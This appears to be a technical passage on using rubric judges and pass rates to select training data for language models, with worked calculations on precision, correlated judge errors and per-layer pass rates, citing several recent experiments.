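In most rubrics, a program can check some of the criteria but not all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes a method for questions about images that grades the two kinds separately. If a criterion requires the answer to give the time shown on a clock, a language model copies the time from the answer and a fixed program compares it with the correct time. If a criterion depends on meaning, such as whether the answer agrees with a differently worded reference, a text judge awards 0, 0.5 or 1. In the experiments, a fixed program checked about 61% of the criteria.

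The model that copies the value is given neither the image nor the correct time, because it might otherwise supply a value that the answer doesn't contain. The program is also restricted to checking values found in the answer. If a model judged whether a description was accurate and the program only confirmed that the judgment was "yes", the verdict would still depend on the model.

The fixed programs made almost no difference on ordinary answers, where the system graded 95.0% of criteria correctly with them and 95.3% without. They helped with answers that discussed the problem but never gave a final result, lowering the false-accept rate from 15.1% to 11.5%. The rate rose to 15.7% when the copying model could see the correct values. A trainer who compared only the systems' overall accuracy would miss these differences.

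These figures measure agreement with a vote among stronger models, so they may hide mistakes that those models share. Errors also accumulate over a rubric. The judge graded every criterion correctly for only 87.3% of the answers, which had about three criteria each.

### How much of the kept data is good

Let p be the share of good candidates for a task, t the chance that a good candidate passes, and f the chance that a bad one passes. A random candidate is good and passes with probability pt, and it is bad and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The pass rate that the trainer observes is the sum:

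observed pass rate = pt + (1 − p)f.

The share of kept candidates that are good, usually called precision, is then

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the results are:

| Good candidates (p) | Observed pass rate | Kept candidates that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 2% | 12% | 16% |
| 0% | 10% | 0% |

The same judge gives very clean data on easy tasks and very dirty data on hard ones. Hard tasks produce so many bad candidates that, even if the judge passes only a small fraction of them, they can equal or outnumber the good ones that pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same result for mathematics, assuming that every correct solution passes.

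*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures a judge's benefit as precision minus the share of good candidates before filtering. In the table, this benefit is 40 percentage points at both p = 50% and p = 10%. It peaks at 50 points when a quarter of the candidates are good. For hard tasks with p = 10%, filtering raises the share of good data from 10% to 50%, so half of the selected data is still bad.

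Drawing more candidates brings more hard tasks into the training set but doesn't change the precision for a given task. If a model can never do a task, every accepted candidate is bad. When f is 0.1, five attempts at such a task produce at least one accepted candidate 41% of the time, and twelve do so 72% of the time.

This also changes the comparison between selection rules. Take the 3,000 invented tasks from earlier, with five attempts at each, and assume that 90% of attempts at the easy tasks are really good, 30% at the medium ones and 5% at the hard ones. A judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would select:

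| Tasks | Kept, all passing candidates | Of these, bad | Kept, one passing candidate per task | Of these, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy | 4,100 | 50 | 1,000 | 12 |
| 1,000 medium | 1,700 | 350 | 875 | 180 |
| 1,000 hard | 700 | 475 | 530 | 359 |
| Total | 6,500 | 875 (13%) | 2,405 | 551 (23%) |

Keeping one candidate per task gives more weight to the tasks where the judge's acceptances are least reliable. The problem may be worse in practice, since the false-accept rate f is probably higher on hard tasks, where mistakes tend to be subtler.

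A trainer who knows t and f can rearrange the first formula to estimate how many candidates are really good:

p = (observed pass rate − f) / (t − f).

An observed pass rate of 18% then implies that 10% of candidates are good, and a rate of 10% implies that none are. With only five attempts, the observed rate is too imprecise to support this estimate, which works better for a large group of similar tasks.

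### Good candidates lost to many gates

False rejects accumulate when a candidate must pass several hard gates. If each gate wrongly fails 5% of the candidates that meet it, and these errors are independent, a good candidate has a 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, chance of passing ten gates. With 30 gates, the number of criteria in a typical Interlock rubric, that chance would fall to 21%.

Extra gates make the selected data cleaner only if some candidates break them. Suppose a bad candidate breaks one of ten gates, and the judge misses the fault 10% of the time. If the candidate has a 95% chance of passing each of the other nine gates, it passes all ten with probability 0.10 × 0.95⁹, or 6.3%. A good candidate, with a 95% chance at every gate, is 9.5 times as likely to pass. The ratio would be the same with only the broken gate (0.95 / 0.10), because the other nine gates remove the same fraction of good and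 bad candidates.

Losing good candidates may matter less than admitting bad ones. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) tested both errors in rejection sampling for programming tasks. Removing three quarters of the correct solutions to every problem changed the trained model's score by only 0.03 percentage points, well within the noise. In another comparison, with the training set's size fixed, replacing a quarter of the correct solutions with copies of the others did not measurably lower the score, because one correct solution could stand in for another. Replacing them with incorrect solutions taught the model errors and lowered its score by 2.57 points.

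*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) draws a similar conclusion that, when choosing among many candidates, a judge can miss some good ones as long as the ones it accepts are reliable. If p is the fraction of candidates that are good, and the judge accepts a fraction t of the good ones and f of the bad ones, the odds that a kept candidate is good are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f. With p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, precision is 50%. Halving f to 0.05 raises it to 67%, while raising t to 1 instead raises it only to 53%.

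This argument has two limits. The programming experiment removed solutions at random and left some for every problem. A judge that rejects good candidates for a consistent reason can eliminate every solution of a certain kind, or whole tasks, as the faulty scripts in VerifierBench did. The evidence is also less clear in reinforcement learning, where false rejects can directly discourage good answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checks, reports that they slowed early learning and lowered the final result. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a judge that passed nearly all correct programs but still gave poor rewards. Its precision was low, but the experiment had only one training run per judge, so it couldn't isolate the effect of false accepts.

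### High scores that are partly luck

A trainer who keeps the highest-scoring candidate faces another problem. Write each candidate's score, relative to the average for the task, as

score = q + e,

where q is its true quality relative to the average and e is the judge's error. Both average zero across all candidates. A high q or a high e raises the score, so the winner will usually have some of each.

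If quality q and grading error e are independent and follow the same distribution, swapping them leaves every score q + e unchanged, so on average they contribute equally to the winner's score. Half of the apparent gain from selection is then real, and the other half is error that happened to favor the winner. If both are normally distributed with different variances, the real share is the variance of q divided by the sum of the two variances.

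For example, suppose that quality and grading error each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 12 scores will be about 23 points above average, but that candidate's true quality will be only 11.5 points above average. A perfect judge would have found a candidate 16.3 points above average. The noisy judge therefore achieves about 71% of the possible improvement, and its scores overstate the actual gain by a factor of two. With four candidates, the winner's score would be 14.6 points above average and its true quality 7.3 points above, because adding candidates increases the real gain and the grading error in the winner's score by the same proportion.

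Grading the selected answers again gives a fairer estimate of their quality, because random errors are unlikely to favour the same answers twice. In RubricHub's selection experiment, the best of 12 answers scored 16 points higher on average than a single answer. A second grading would show how much of that advantage came from random errors, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

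### Effects on trained models

Hao and colleagues, in Interlock, tested directly how the judge affects rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They graded one pool of attempts by Qwen3.6-27B in two ways, using the same judge model, rubrics and acceptance rule. The text judge received a written version of the starting files, the final files and the changes between them. The agent judge could inspect the files and run its own scripts. Hao and colleagues then trained a copy of the model on each selection, with the same settings and amount of training:

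| Selection | AutomationBench | JobBench Main | JobBench Easy | Harvey LAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.33 | 14.11 | 54.46 | 73.96 |
| Text judge | 13.17 | 15.14 | 56.53 | 75.28 |
| Agent judge | 18.33 | 18.46 | 61.10 | 77.85 |

The agent judge's selection gave better results on all four measures, by 2.6 to 5.2 points. Training on the text judge's selection improved three of them slightly and lowered AutomationBench by 1.2 points. That drop is only seven of 600 tasks, so it may be noise, but the text judge's selection clearly helped much less.

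The rubrics help explain the gap. About 41% of Interlock's criteria require the judge to recompute a result, and another 11% require it to compare the starting files with the final ones. An agent judge can do both with a script. The agent judge wrote only 11% more text per attempt than the text judge (12,280 tokens against 11,030), not counting the file contents and script results it had to read. The experiment has one training run for each judge and doesn't show whether false accepts or false rejects contributed more to the gap.

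Li and colleagues made a similar comparison in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on RubricHub's medical questions with four different judges:

| Judge | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.3 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.3 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Even the weakest judge led to a large improvement, but the two largest judges led to scores 4 to 8 points higher than the 30B model did. This is surprising, because agreement with humans levelled off at about 30 billion parameters. An average over 940 criteria may hide differences on the harder ones, or on the unusual answers that a model produces during training.

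Adding negative criteria, which subtract points for a fault, lowered the trained model's HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2 and its LLMEval-Med score by about a point. Li and colleagues attribute this to the judge's low accuracy on such criteria, so they used only positive ones. The finding comes from one judge in one subject, but it is a reason to test penalties before relying on them. A rubric writer can often state the requirement positively instead. For example, "the memo invents an invoice" can become "every invoice in the memo appears in the source files", which gives the judge a list to check rather than leaving the search method open.

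*Checking the Checkers* reports a sharper boundary from another reinforcement learning experiment. Judges with 81% accuracy or less left the model worse than before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. These thresholds don't hold generally, because the medical experiment greatly improved a base model using a 7B judge that agreed only moderately with humans. Training with an unreliable judge can still help a base model, which has much to learn about answering questions at all, but it can do more harm to a model that already does the task well. The same accuracy can also mean very different precision on easy and hard tasks.

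### Repeated grading

A trainer can grade each candidate several times and take the majority verdict or the average score. This reduces errors that vary from one grading to the next, but not errors that recur. If the random part of the error has variance r and the recurring part has variance s, the average of m gradings has error variance

r/m + s.

In the earlier example, half of the best candidate's apparent gain was real. If the error there is half random and half recurring, grading everything four times would raise the real share from 50% to 62%, and no amount of repetition could raise it above 67%.

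Agent judges may have little random error to remove. The judge in *BankerToolBench* had a standard deviation of only 0.4% across repeated runs, but it still disagreed with the bankers on about 12% of criteria. Running it again would mostly produce the same disagreements.

Repeated grading brought modest benefits at best in the experiments. The study of rubric checks for research and coding agents found that majority voting helped consistently, though each extra vote helped less. Rao and Callison-Burch got mixed results on chatbot answers. Repeated grading raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 2.1 to 5.4 points, but that judge's agreement with the reference verdicts stayed close to chance. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each setting once, so some of these changes could be noise.

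*RAR^2* (2026) collects repeated verdicts on each criterion, uses them to estimate how reliable the criterion is, and drops unreliable criteria. Reinforcement learning with the remaining criteria beat strong alternatives on three benchmarks and with two model sizes. The same method could help a trainer find ambiguous gates, but it can't detect a criterion that the judge gets wrong every time.

### Several judges and shared errors

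Using different models should help more, because one model may catch what another misses. Suppose three judges each have t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, only 10% of candidates are good, and the trainer keeps a candidate only if all three pass it. If their errors are independent, a bad candidate passes with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and about 99% of the kept data is good. If the judges all make exactly the same errors, the second and third add nothing, and only 50% of the kept data is good.

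Real judges fall in between. Suppose half of each judge's false accepts involve faults that all the judges miss, such as a duplicate entry that looks like a normal deposit. Then f can't fall below 5%, and at most 69% of the kept data can be good, even if the judges never reject a good candidate. Adding more judges with the same weakness wouldn't change this, because they would accept those candidates too.

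If n judges have equally variable errors and an average correlation ρ between them, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single judge. The panel is therefore worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However many judges the trainer adds, this number can't exceed 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors of nine models from seven developers were. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on examples that had each been labelled by 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 examples, where independent errors would have produced less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges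 would have been right 99.99% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

Accurate judges can still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each was 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth only 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as similar between models from different developers as between models from the same developer. The correlation between the errors of these strong models and those of smaller open-weight models was much lower, at about 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six strong ones raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right only 91.5%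 of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority of the three strong judges, because the open-weight judges made many more errors.

This may explain why studies disagree about whether panels beat single judges. Kohli found that the best single judge equalled or beat the full panel on every dataset. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that a panel of three model families was less accurate than its best judge (57.1% against 60.4%). In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel beat every member. Errors correlated at 0.53 between prompts within a model family and at 0.34 between families, so a new family contributed more than a new prompt. It therefore makes sense to compare a panel with its best member on labelled examples before using the full panel.

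The judge can also make the same errors as the model that wrote the candidates. GraphForge used one model for both jobs, which carries this risk. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment with wrong reference answers drawn from the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of these answers in the training data, and by 9.8 points with 100%. A judge from another model family reduces this risk, but a calculation from the source files is safer because it doesn't depend on any model's reading of them.

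### Fewer and sharper gates

The trainer can test whether a gate catches enough to justify its false rejects by grading a few good candidates and a few with the fault it should catch. If the gate rejects many of the good ones, it needs better wording or should become a soft criterion. If it misses the fault, it needs a better check. For example, a script that recomputes the sum is a better check for a wrong total than another vote from judges that overlook numbers.

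Judges also need a way to report that they can't decide. Rao and Callison-Burch let theirs answer "cannot assess", and the user chooses how to handle that answer. By default, the framework leaves the criterion out of the score. This is reasonable for a soft criterion but dangerous for a gate, because a candidate could enter the training set without a judge confirming that it meets the requirement. For a gate, the trainer should count "cannot assess" as a failure or send the candidate to an agent judge.

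False accepts cause most of the harm in rejection sampling, so a second check can focus on the accepted candidates. Suppose 10% of candidates are good, and the first check accepts 90% of the good ones (t = 0.9) and 10% of the bad ones (f = 0.1). It then passes 18% of all candidates. A second check with the same error rates and independent errors would run only on that 18% and raise the precision from 50% to 90%. It would also reject a tenth of the good candidates that passed the first check. The second check should use a different method, such as a script after a text judge, to make the errors as independent as possible.

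Having humans grade a small sample shows whether any of this has worked. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. If humans find 10 bad candidates in a random sample of 100 accepted ones, the true share of bad data is probably between about 5% and 18%. Hard tasks should be sampled separately. In the invented set of 3,000 tasks, 13% of the data is bad overall under the keep-all rule, but 68% is bad on the hard tasks.

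## Pass rates for each layer of the rubric as a training signal

The verdicts used to select candidates also show how the rejected ones failed. A trainer who records them separately for the gates and the soft criteria can distinguish tasks the model can't do from tasks it does correctly but not well.

### Rates for each layer

Suppose a trainer draws n candidates for a task whose rubric has several gates, a soft score from 0 to 1 and a threshold on that score. Four quantities describe the result:

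- the pass rate of each gate, which is the share of the n candidates that pass it
- the gate rate G, which is the share that pass every gate
- the average soft score of the candidates that pass every gate
- the share A of those gate-passers whose soft score reaches the threshold

A candidate must pass the gates and reach the threshold, so

acceptance rate = G × A.

If six of eight memos pass the gates and three of those six reach the threshold, the acceptance rate is 6/8 × 3/6 = 3/8. This holds whether or not the two layers are independent, because the second rate counts only memos that passed the gates.

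The gate rate can't be higher than the pass rate of the strictest gate, and it is often much lower. On the benchmark in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a model must meet every criterion to pass a task, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passes 40.4% of tasks. On a task with 20 independent criteria, a model that met each one 95.6% of the time would pass about as often.

The average soft score does not determine A. With a threshold of 0.7, four samples that pass the gate give A = 0 if they all score 0.6, but A = 1/2 if they score 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, even though the average is the same.

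If no candidate passes the gates, A and the average soft score of passing candidates are undefined. The trainer can still look at the soft scores of rejected candidates, but a pipeline that stops at the first failed gate doesn't produce them, so it is worth grading a few rejected candidates in full.

### Four tasks that need different treatment

In this invented example, a model makes eight attempts at each of four office tasks, and the threshold is 0.7:

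| Task | Pass all gates | Average soft score | Gate-passers that reach 0.7 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reconciliation | 8/8 | 0.95 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| Supplier reconciliation | 3/8 | 0.6 | 2/3 | 2/8 |
| Payroll correction | 0/8 | 0.9 (all attempts) | none to count | 0/8 |
| Board summary | 8/8 | 0.3 | 0/8 | 0/8 |

The model has almost nothing left to learn from the bank reconciliation. The trainer might keep one or two attempts so that the model doesn't lose the skill, and use the sampling budget for other tasks.

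The supplier reconciliation is the most useful of the four. The model produced two good attempts to train on, and its failures leave room for improvement. Further attempts would probably produce more accepted memos.

Every payroll correction fails the gates despite good soft scores. The model may lack a skill, such as applying the right tax rate, or a gate may be wrong. The pass rate for each gate can help distinguish these cases. If one gate fails all eight attempts and the others pass all eight, the trainer should inspect that gate first. If each gate passes about half the attempts but no attempt passes them all, the model can meet each requirement individually, and more sampling may produce an attempt that meets them all.

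The board summary has correct figures but poor writing. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would fill the training set with poor summaries. The trainer could take candidates from a stronger model, or use reinforcement learning, which can reward a summary that scores 0.4 more than one that scores 0.2. The soft criteria also need checking, because they may require things the user didn't request.

A single number hides these differences. The acceptance rate is zero for both the payroll correction and the board summary. The average gated score, counting any attempt that fails a gate as zero, is 0.23 for the supplier reconciliation and 0.30 for the board summary, so the most useful task looks slightly worse than one with no acceptable attempts. A flat weighted sum is no better. If one gate carries half the weight and the failed supplier memos also average 0.6 on the soft criteria, the supplier reconciliation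 scores 0.49, the payroll correction 0.45 and the board summary 0.65.

Real systems show similar discrepancies. On *EverydayBench*, one system ranks 17th of 19 by average score but 8th by the share of tasks it passes.

Published work rarely reports rates by layer, and no experiment seems to separate G from A, act on the difference and measure the trained model. *MetaRubric* (2026), a reinforcement learning method, comes closest. It pools criteria with the same role because failures on any one criterion are too sparse to guide its weight. At the end of each training stage, a separate grading pass measures how often the model fails each group of criteria. The method then gives more weight to groups with above-average failure rates, within limits that preserve the rubric's priorities. Most other evidence concerns the pass rates of whole answers or single criteria, and nearly all of it comes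 from reinforcement learning.

### What eight candidates can show

Pass rates from eight candidates are rough estimates. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail all eight attempts with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%. The 95% intervals (by Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples) are wide:

| Observed | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|
| 0/8 | 0 to 0.32 |
| 3/8 | 0.14 to 0.69 |
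| 8/8 | 0.68 to 1 |

If the true rate is near one half, about 96 candidates are needed to narrow the interval to ten percentage points on either side. Rates within the soft layer are even less certain because they are calculated only from candidates that pass the gate. In the supplier reconciliation, two of the three candidates that passed the gate reached the threshold, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.21 to 0.94. These intervals account only for sampling error. False accepts also raise the observed rates, and sampling more candidates doesn't correct that.

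In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) measured how repeatable such pass rates are. They drew 48 answers per prompt and compared each criterion's pass rate across separate blocks of eight. The correlation between blocks was 0.94 to 0.96 over all criteria, but only about 0.71 over those that passed between 10% and 90% of the time. The overall figure is high because it includes many criteria that nearly always pass or nearly always fail. Trainers usually want to measure the criteria with intermediate pass rates, which are the least repeatable.

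They also tested whether pass rates make a good training signal. Their method treats criteria like exam questions of different difficulty and estimates an answer's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. When they set the difficulties from observed pass rates, the trained 4-billion-parameter model met 73.4 to 73.6% of criteria across four datasets, about the same as the 73.4% from ordinary GRPO. When a small network predicted the difficulties from the prompt and criterion text, the model met 74.6%, and updating that network during training raised this to 75.1%. The network also estimated how sharply each criterion separates good answers from bad ones, so sampling noise may explain only part of the gap. They trained the model once per setting.

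Pooling helps when the trainer needs a rate for a kind of work rather than a single task. A hundred payroll tasks with eight attempts each give a fairly precise gate rate for payroll work. The estimate is less precise than one from 800 unrelated attempts, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

### Choosing and ordering tasks

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, used pass rates to assemble training data for a model that answers questions about images. The model, which has 8 billion parameters, answered each question eight times. Tian and colleagues then sorted the questions by the number of correct answers:

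| Correct answers | Band | Examples in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | hard | 18,121 (36.1%) |
| 1 to 5 of 8 | medium | 25,306 (50.4%) |
| 6 or 7 of 8 | simple | 6,821 (13.6%) |
| 8 of 8 | discarded | 0 |

The final set has 50,248 examples from 17 sources. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a rubric for each example after this sorting, so the bands are in effect pass rates for a single gate, the correctness of the final answer, and don't reflect how many criteria the answers met. Discarding the 8/8 questions may have removed cases like the board summary, where the model always reaches the right answer but supports it with a false claim about the image.

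With eight answers per question, many questions also end up in the wrong band. If the model gets a question right 90% of the time, the trainer would discard it in 43% of cases. A question with a true pass rate of 70% is about equally likely to end up as medium (45%) or simple (49%).

Tian and colleagues trained the model on this set by reinforcement learning, once with a reward for correct answers only and once with rubric scores added:

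| Training | General and academic questions | Visual mathematics, charts and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.93 | 58.45 |
| Answers only | 66.25 | 61.94 |
| Answers and rubrics | 68.04 | 62.45 |

Adding rubrics raised the averages by 1.8 and 0.5 points. Both runs used the same 50,248 examples, so the gains don't measure the effect of the bands, and *V-Rubrics* doesn't compare this mix with a different one. The mix would also be a poor fit for rejection sampling from the same model. More than a third of the questions had no correct answer in eight attempts, so most of those questions would contribute no training examples. Reinforcement learning can still use the rubric to reward partly correct answers to them.

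In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) directly tested choosing tasks by pass rate, training agents on household, shopping and database tasks at the same time. At each step, the agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. In 62.9% of these groups, all eight attempts earned the same reward, so comparing them gave GRPO no training signal. One method they tested keeps the 64 groups with the highest reward variance. For a pass/fail reward with pass rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), so this method favours tasks with a pass rate near one half.

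RISED itself uses its rubric only to choose which attempts the model trains on, and the reward still comes from the environment. A judge tags each attempt with behaviours from a fixed list of 59, such as revising a plan after a failure or repeating a failed action, and the tag counts for each group of attempts form its profile. The method then picks groups one at a time, favouring those whose profiles resemble that of the whole batch and differ from those of the groups already chosen.

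An earlier experiment gave Wang and colleagues reason to expect this to work. They trained an agent on shopping tasks alone and measured its progress in three other environments. That progress correlated more strongly with the similarity of the tag profiles (a rank correlation of 0.60) than with the similarity of the training gradients (0.18).

The main results are average pass rates over the three environments:

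| Groups used at each step | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 64, without selection | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| All 128 | 51.5 | 57.9 |
| 64 of 128, by reward variance within each environment | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| 64 of 128, by RISED | 54.2 | 58.5 |

Selecting by variance beat training on all 128 groups for the smaller model but not for the larger one, where the difference was well within the variation between runs. RISED did best on both, beating the strongest alternative by 1.2 and 0.6 points. But its result also reflects two other uses of the tags. RISED trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that can see descriptions of desirable behaviours, and it sometimes warns the agent about common mistakes. Removing either the selection or these additions lowered the smaller model's overall result, so selection seems to contribute.

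The selected groups' reward variance was only 1.1 times the average of all 128, so the tags capture something that pass rates don't. In rejection sampling, a trainer could use such profiles to choose accepted trajectories that show different behaviours, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) introduces 13 criteria one at a time, every 100 steps for creative writing and every 50 for medical conversations, and gives the newest criterion half the weight. The schedule is fixed, so new criteria are added whether or not the model has met the earlier ones. Training could instead use pass rates to time each addition, for example by adding the next criterion after the model passes the current one in 80% of attempts, but this is untested.

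### Criteria that every candidate passes

Many criteria don't separate the candidates. Yazdani and colleagues found that 52 to 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and model, gave the same verdict for every answer in a group.

*FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removed criteria that every report passed or every report failed from an evaluation of financial reports. Of the 3,687 criteria on which three judges agreed for every report, all ten systems' reports passed 1,056 and failed 31. Dropping these widened the gap between the best and worst systems from 25.6 to 36.4 points and left the ranking unchanged. Both effects follow from arithmetic. The dropped criteria contributed equally to every system's score, so scoring on the remaining 2,600, or 70.5% of the original set, divides every gap by 0.705 and preserves the order. The scores are more spread out but contain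 no new information about which system is better.

A trainer who drops criteria that every candidate passes should recalculate the threshold, since those criteria make it easier to reach. Gates are worth keeping even when every candidate so far has passed them.

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, made this kind of removal part of a reinforcement learning method for agents. For each task, the agent makes six attempts. A judge proposes criteria from the task's instructions, adds more after reading each attempt, and merges them into one list. It then gives each attempt a pass, a fail or "not applicable" on every criterion. The method drops every criterion that no attempt failed. If an attempt passes p of the remaining criteria and fails f, its reward is

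R = (p − f) / (p + f).

GRPO then turns the reward differences within the group into a training signal. Suppose four criteria remain, three attempts pass three of them, and the other three pass one. The rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. Subtracting the mean (0) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.5) gives +1 and −1, so training makes the first three attempts more probable and the others less probable.

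If the rubric had kept six further criteria that every attempt passed, the rewards would be 0.8 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Normalizing them would again give +1 and −1. When every criterion applies to every attempt, dropping the criteria that every attempt passes makes no difference to this part of the method.

Dropping criteria that every attempt passed does affect how DRACO distributes the signal over an attempt's steps. The judge identifies the steps responsible for each verdict, and a step's quality is the share of passes among the remaining verdicts attributed to it. High-quality steps get most of the credit for an above-average attempt, and low-quality steps get most of the blame for a below-average one. Suppose a step helped to pass two criteria that every attempt passed, and caused a failure on a third. Its quality is 2/3 if all three criteria count,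 but 0 if the first two are dropped, so it gets much more of the blame in a below-average attempt.

The agent, a 27-billion-parameter model, trained on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated environment of everyday apps such as Spotify and Venmo. The table shows the percentage of test tasks it completed:

| Training | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 |
| Pass/fail reward from unit tests | 80.0 | 59.9 |
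| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 |
| Fixed rubric, credit by step | 81.9 | 59.4 |
| New criteria for each group | 82.1 | 59.3 |
| New criteria and credit by step (DRACO) | 85.3 | 61.5 |

DRACO did best in both columns, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dropping criteria. Only the settings with new criteria drop any, and their criteria also differ from those in the fixed rubric. Without step credit, the new criteria raised the score by one point on normal tasks and lowered it by about one on harder tasks, which is no clear improvement.

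The fixed rubric's pass rate reached the mid-90s within about 25 of the 100 training steps, leaving little for it to measure. It still produced 11.7 of DRACO's 15.9 points of improvement on normal tasks. Some of this gain doesn't depend on the rubric, since training on random rewards brought the agent to 74.0%.

A trainer can split a criterion that all candidates pass into narrower ones instead of dropping it. *RuACT* (2026), another reinforcement learning method, does this and keeps up to three new criteria that some candidates pass and others fail. The new criteria share the old one's weight, so the requirement doesn't become more important. A separate judge giving graded scores found differences in quality for 71% of the criteria that all eight answers had passed. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 57.3 on four medical and scientific benchmarks, compared with 56.5 with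 ordinary GRPO.

### Criteria that every candidate fails

*RuACT* also has the best evidence on 0/8 results. In medical training with the same model, all eight answers failed 25% of the criteria, and all eight passed another 36%. Three quarters of the questions had criteria of both kinds, so an average over the rubric would have hidden the uniform failures and the uniform passes.

Drawing 64 new answers per question produced at least one that met the failed criterion in only 21% of cases. Chance explains few of the remaining failures, because a criterion with a true pass rate of 20% would almost certainly be met at least once in 64 attempts.

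Stating the criterion in the prompt worked much better than giving generic instructions. In a test on 100 failed criteria, it raised the share of answers that met the criterion from 1.1% to 91.3%, compared with 3.4% for generic instructions. The model could usually meet these criteria but rarely did so unless the prompt stated them.

*RuACT* tries to teach the model to meet criteria it has failed without needing to see them in the prompt. It adds up to three failed criteria to the prompt and samples one more answer. If that answer scores higher than all the ordinary ones, the method trains the model to make the same predictions without the added criteria as it does with them. This alone raised the average from 56.5 to 57.6, and combining it with the finer criteria raised it to 59.1. Of the criteria the model initially failed, the combined method led it to meet 43% at least once in eight answers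 without added criteria in the prompt, compared with 35% after ordinary GRPO. This is the clearest test of treating criteria met in 0/8 answers differently from those met in 8/8, although the criteria were weighted and not hard gates.

A trainer could apply the same idea to rejection sampling by stating the failed requirement in the prompt, keeping the candidates that pass the full rubric, and training on them paired with the original prompt. *RuACT* doesn't test this version. It may work less well on files than on medical questions, since an agent that misreads a payroll table may still misread it when told to give the right total.

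Prompting can also help to find faulty gates. If all eight payroll corrections fail a gate, the trainer can try two checks:

1. Grade an attempt that is known to be good. If it fails, the gate is probably broken.
2. State the gate's requirement in the prompt and sample again. If the new attempts pass, the gate can be met and the model was leaving something out.

A gate can pass the second check and still be unfair. The model-written security checks that Asgari and colleagues studied required advice that wasn't part of the task, and a model would probably supply that advice if told to. The trainer still has to compare the gate with the original request. This procedure follows from the evidence, but no one has published a test of it.

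### How many candidates to draw and how to weight them

For a 95% chance of at least one accepted candidate, it takes 11 attempts at an acceptance rate of 0.25 and 59 at 0.05. But the supplier reconciliation's 2/8 is compatible with acceptance rates from 0.07 to 0.59, so it could take anywhere from 4 to about 40 attempts. It is safer to draw candidates in small batches until enough are accepted, as in *3DCodeFactory*. If all 8 candidates are rejected, the *RuACT* results suggest changing the prompt or the teacher before making dozens more attempts.

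The pass rates for each layer also show where the grading money is spent. Suppose two tasks each have an acceptance rate of one quarter. In the first, a quarter of the candidates pass the gates and all of those reach the threshold (G = 1/4, A = 1). In the second, all pass the gates and a quarter reach the threshold (G = 1, A = 1/4). If the gates are cheap scripts and the soft criteria need an expensive agent judge, the second task requires four times as much grading by the judge for each accepted candidate.

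In reinforcement learning, trainers can also save money by judging fewer criteria. Yazdani and colleagues' method chooses the criteria likely to reveal most about the current answers. When it judged half the criteria, the trained model's overall score was within 0.1 points of that of a model trained using ordinary GRPO with full judging, and each training step took about a quarter less time on the medical and science datasets. A trainer using rejection sampling can skip soft criteria this way, but not gates.

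Pass rates can also set the weight of each accepted example. Dividing each example's weight by the number of accepted candidates for its task gives every task with an accepted candidate the same total weight, so the eight bank reconciliations together would count as much as the two supplier memos. Giving still more weight to tasks with low acceptance rates is risky because their rates are imprecise and false accepts make up a larger share of their accepted examples.

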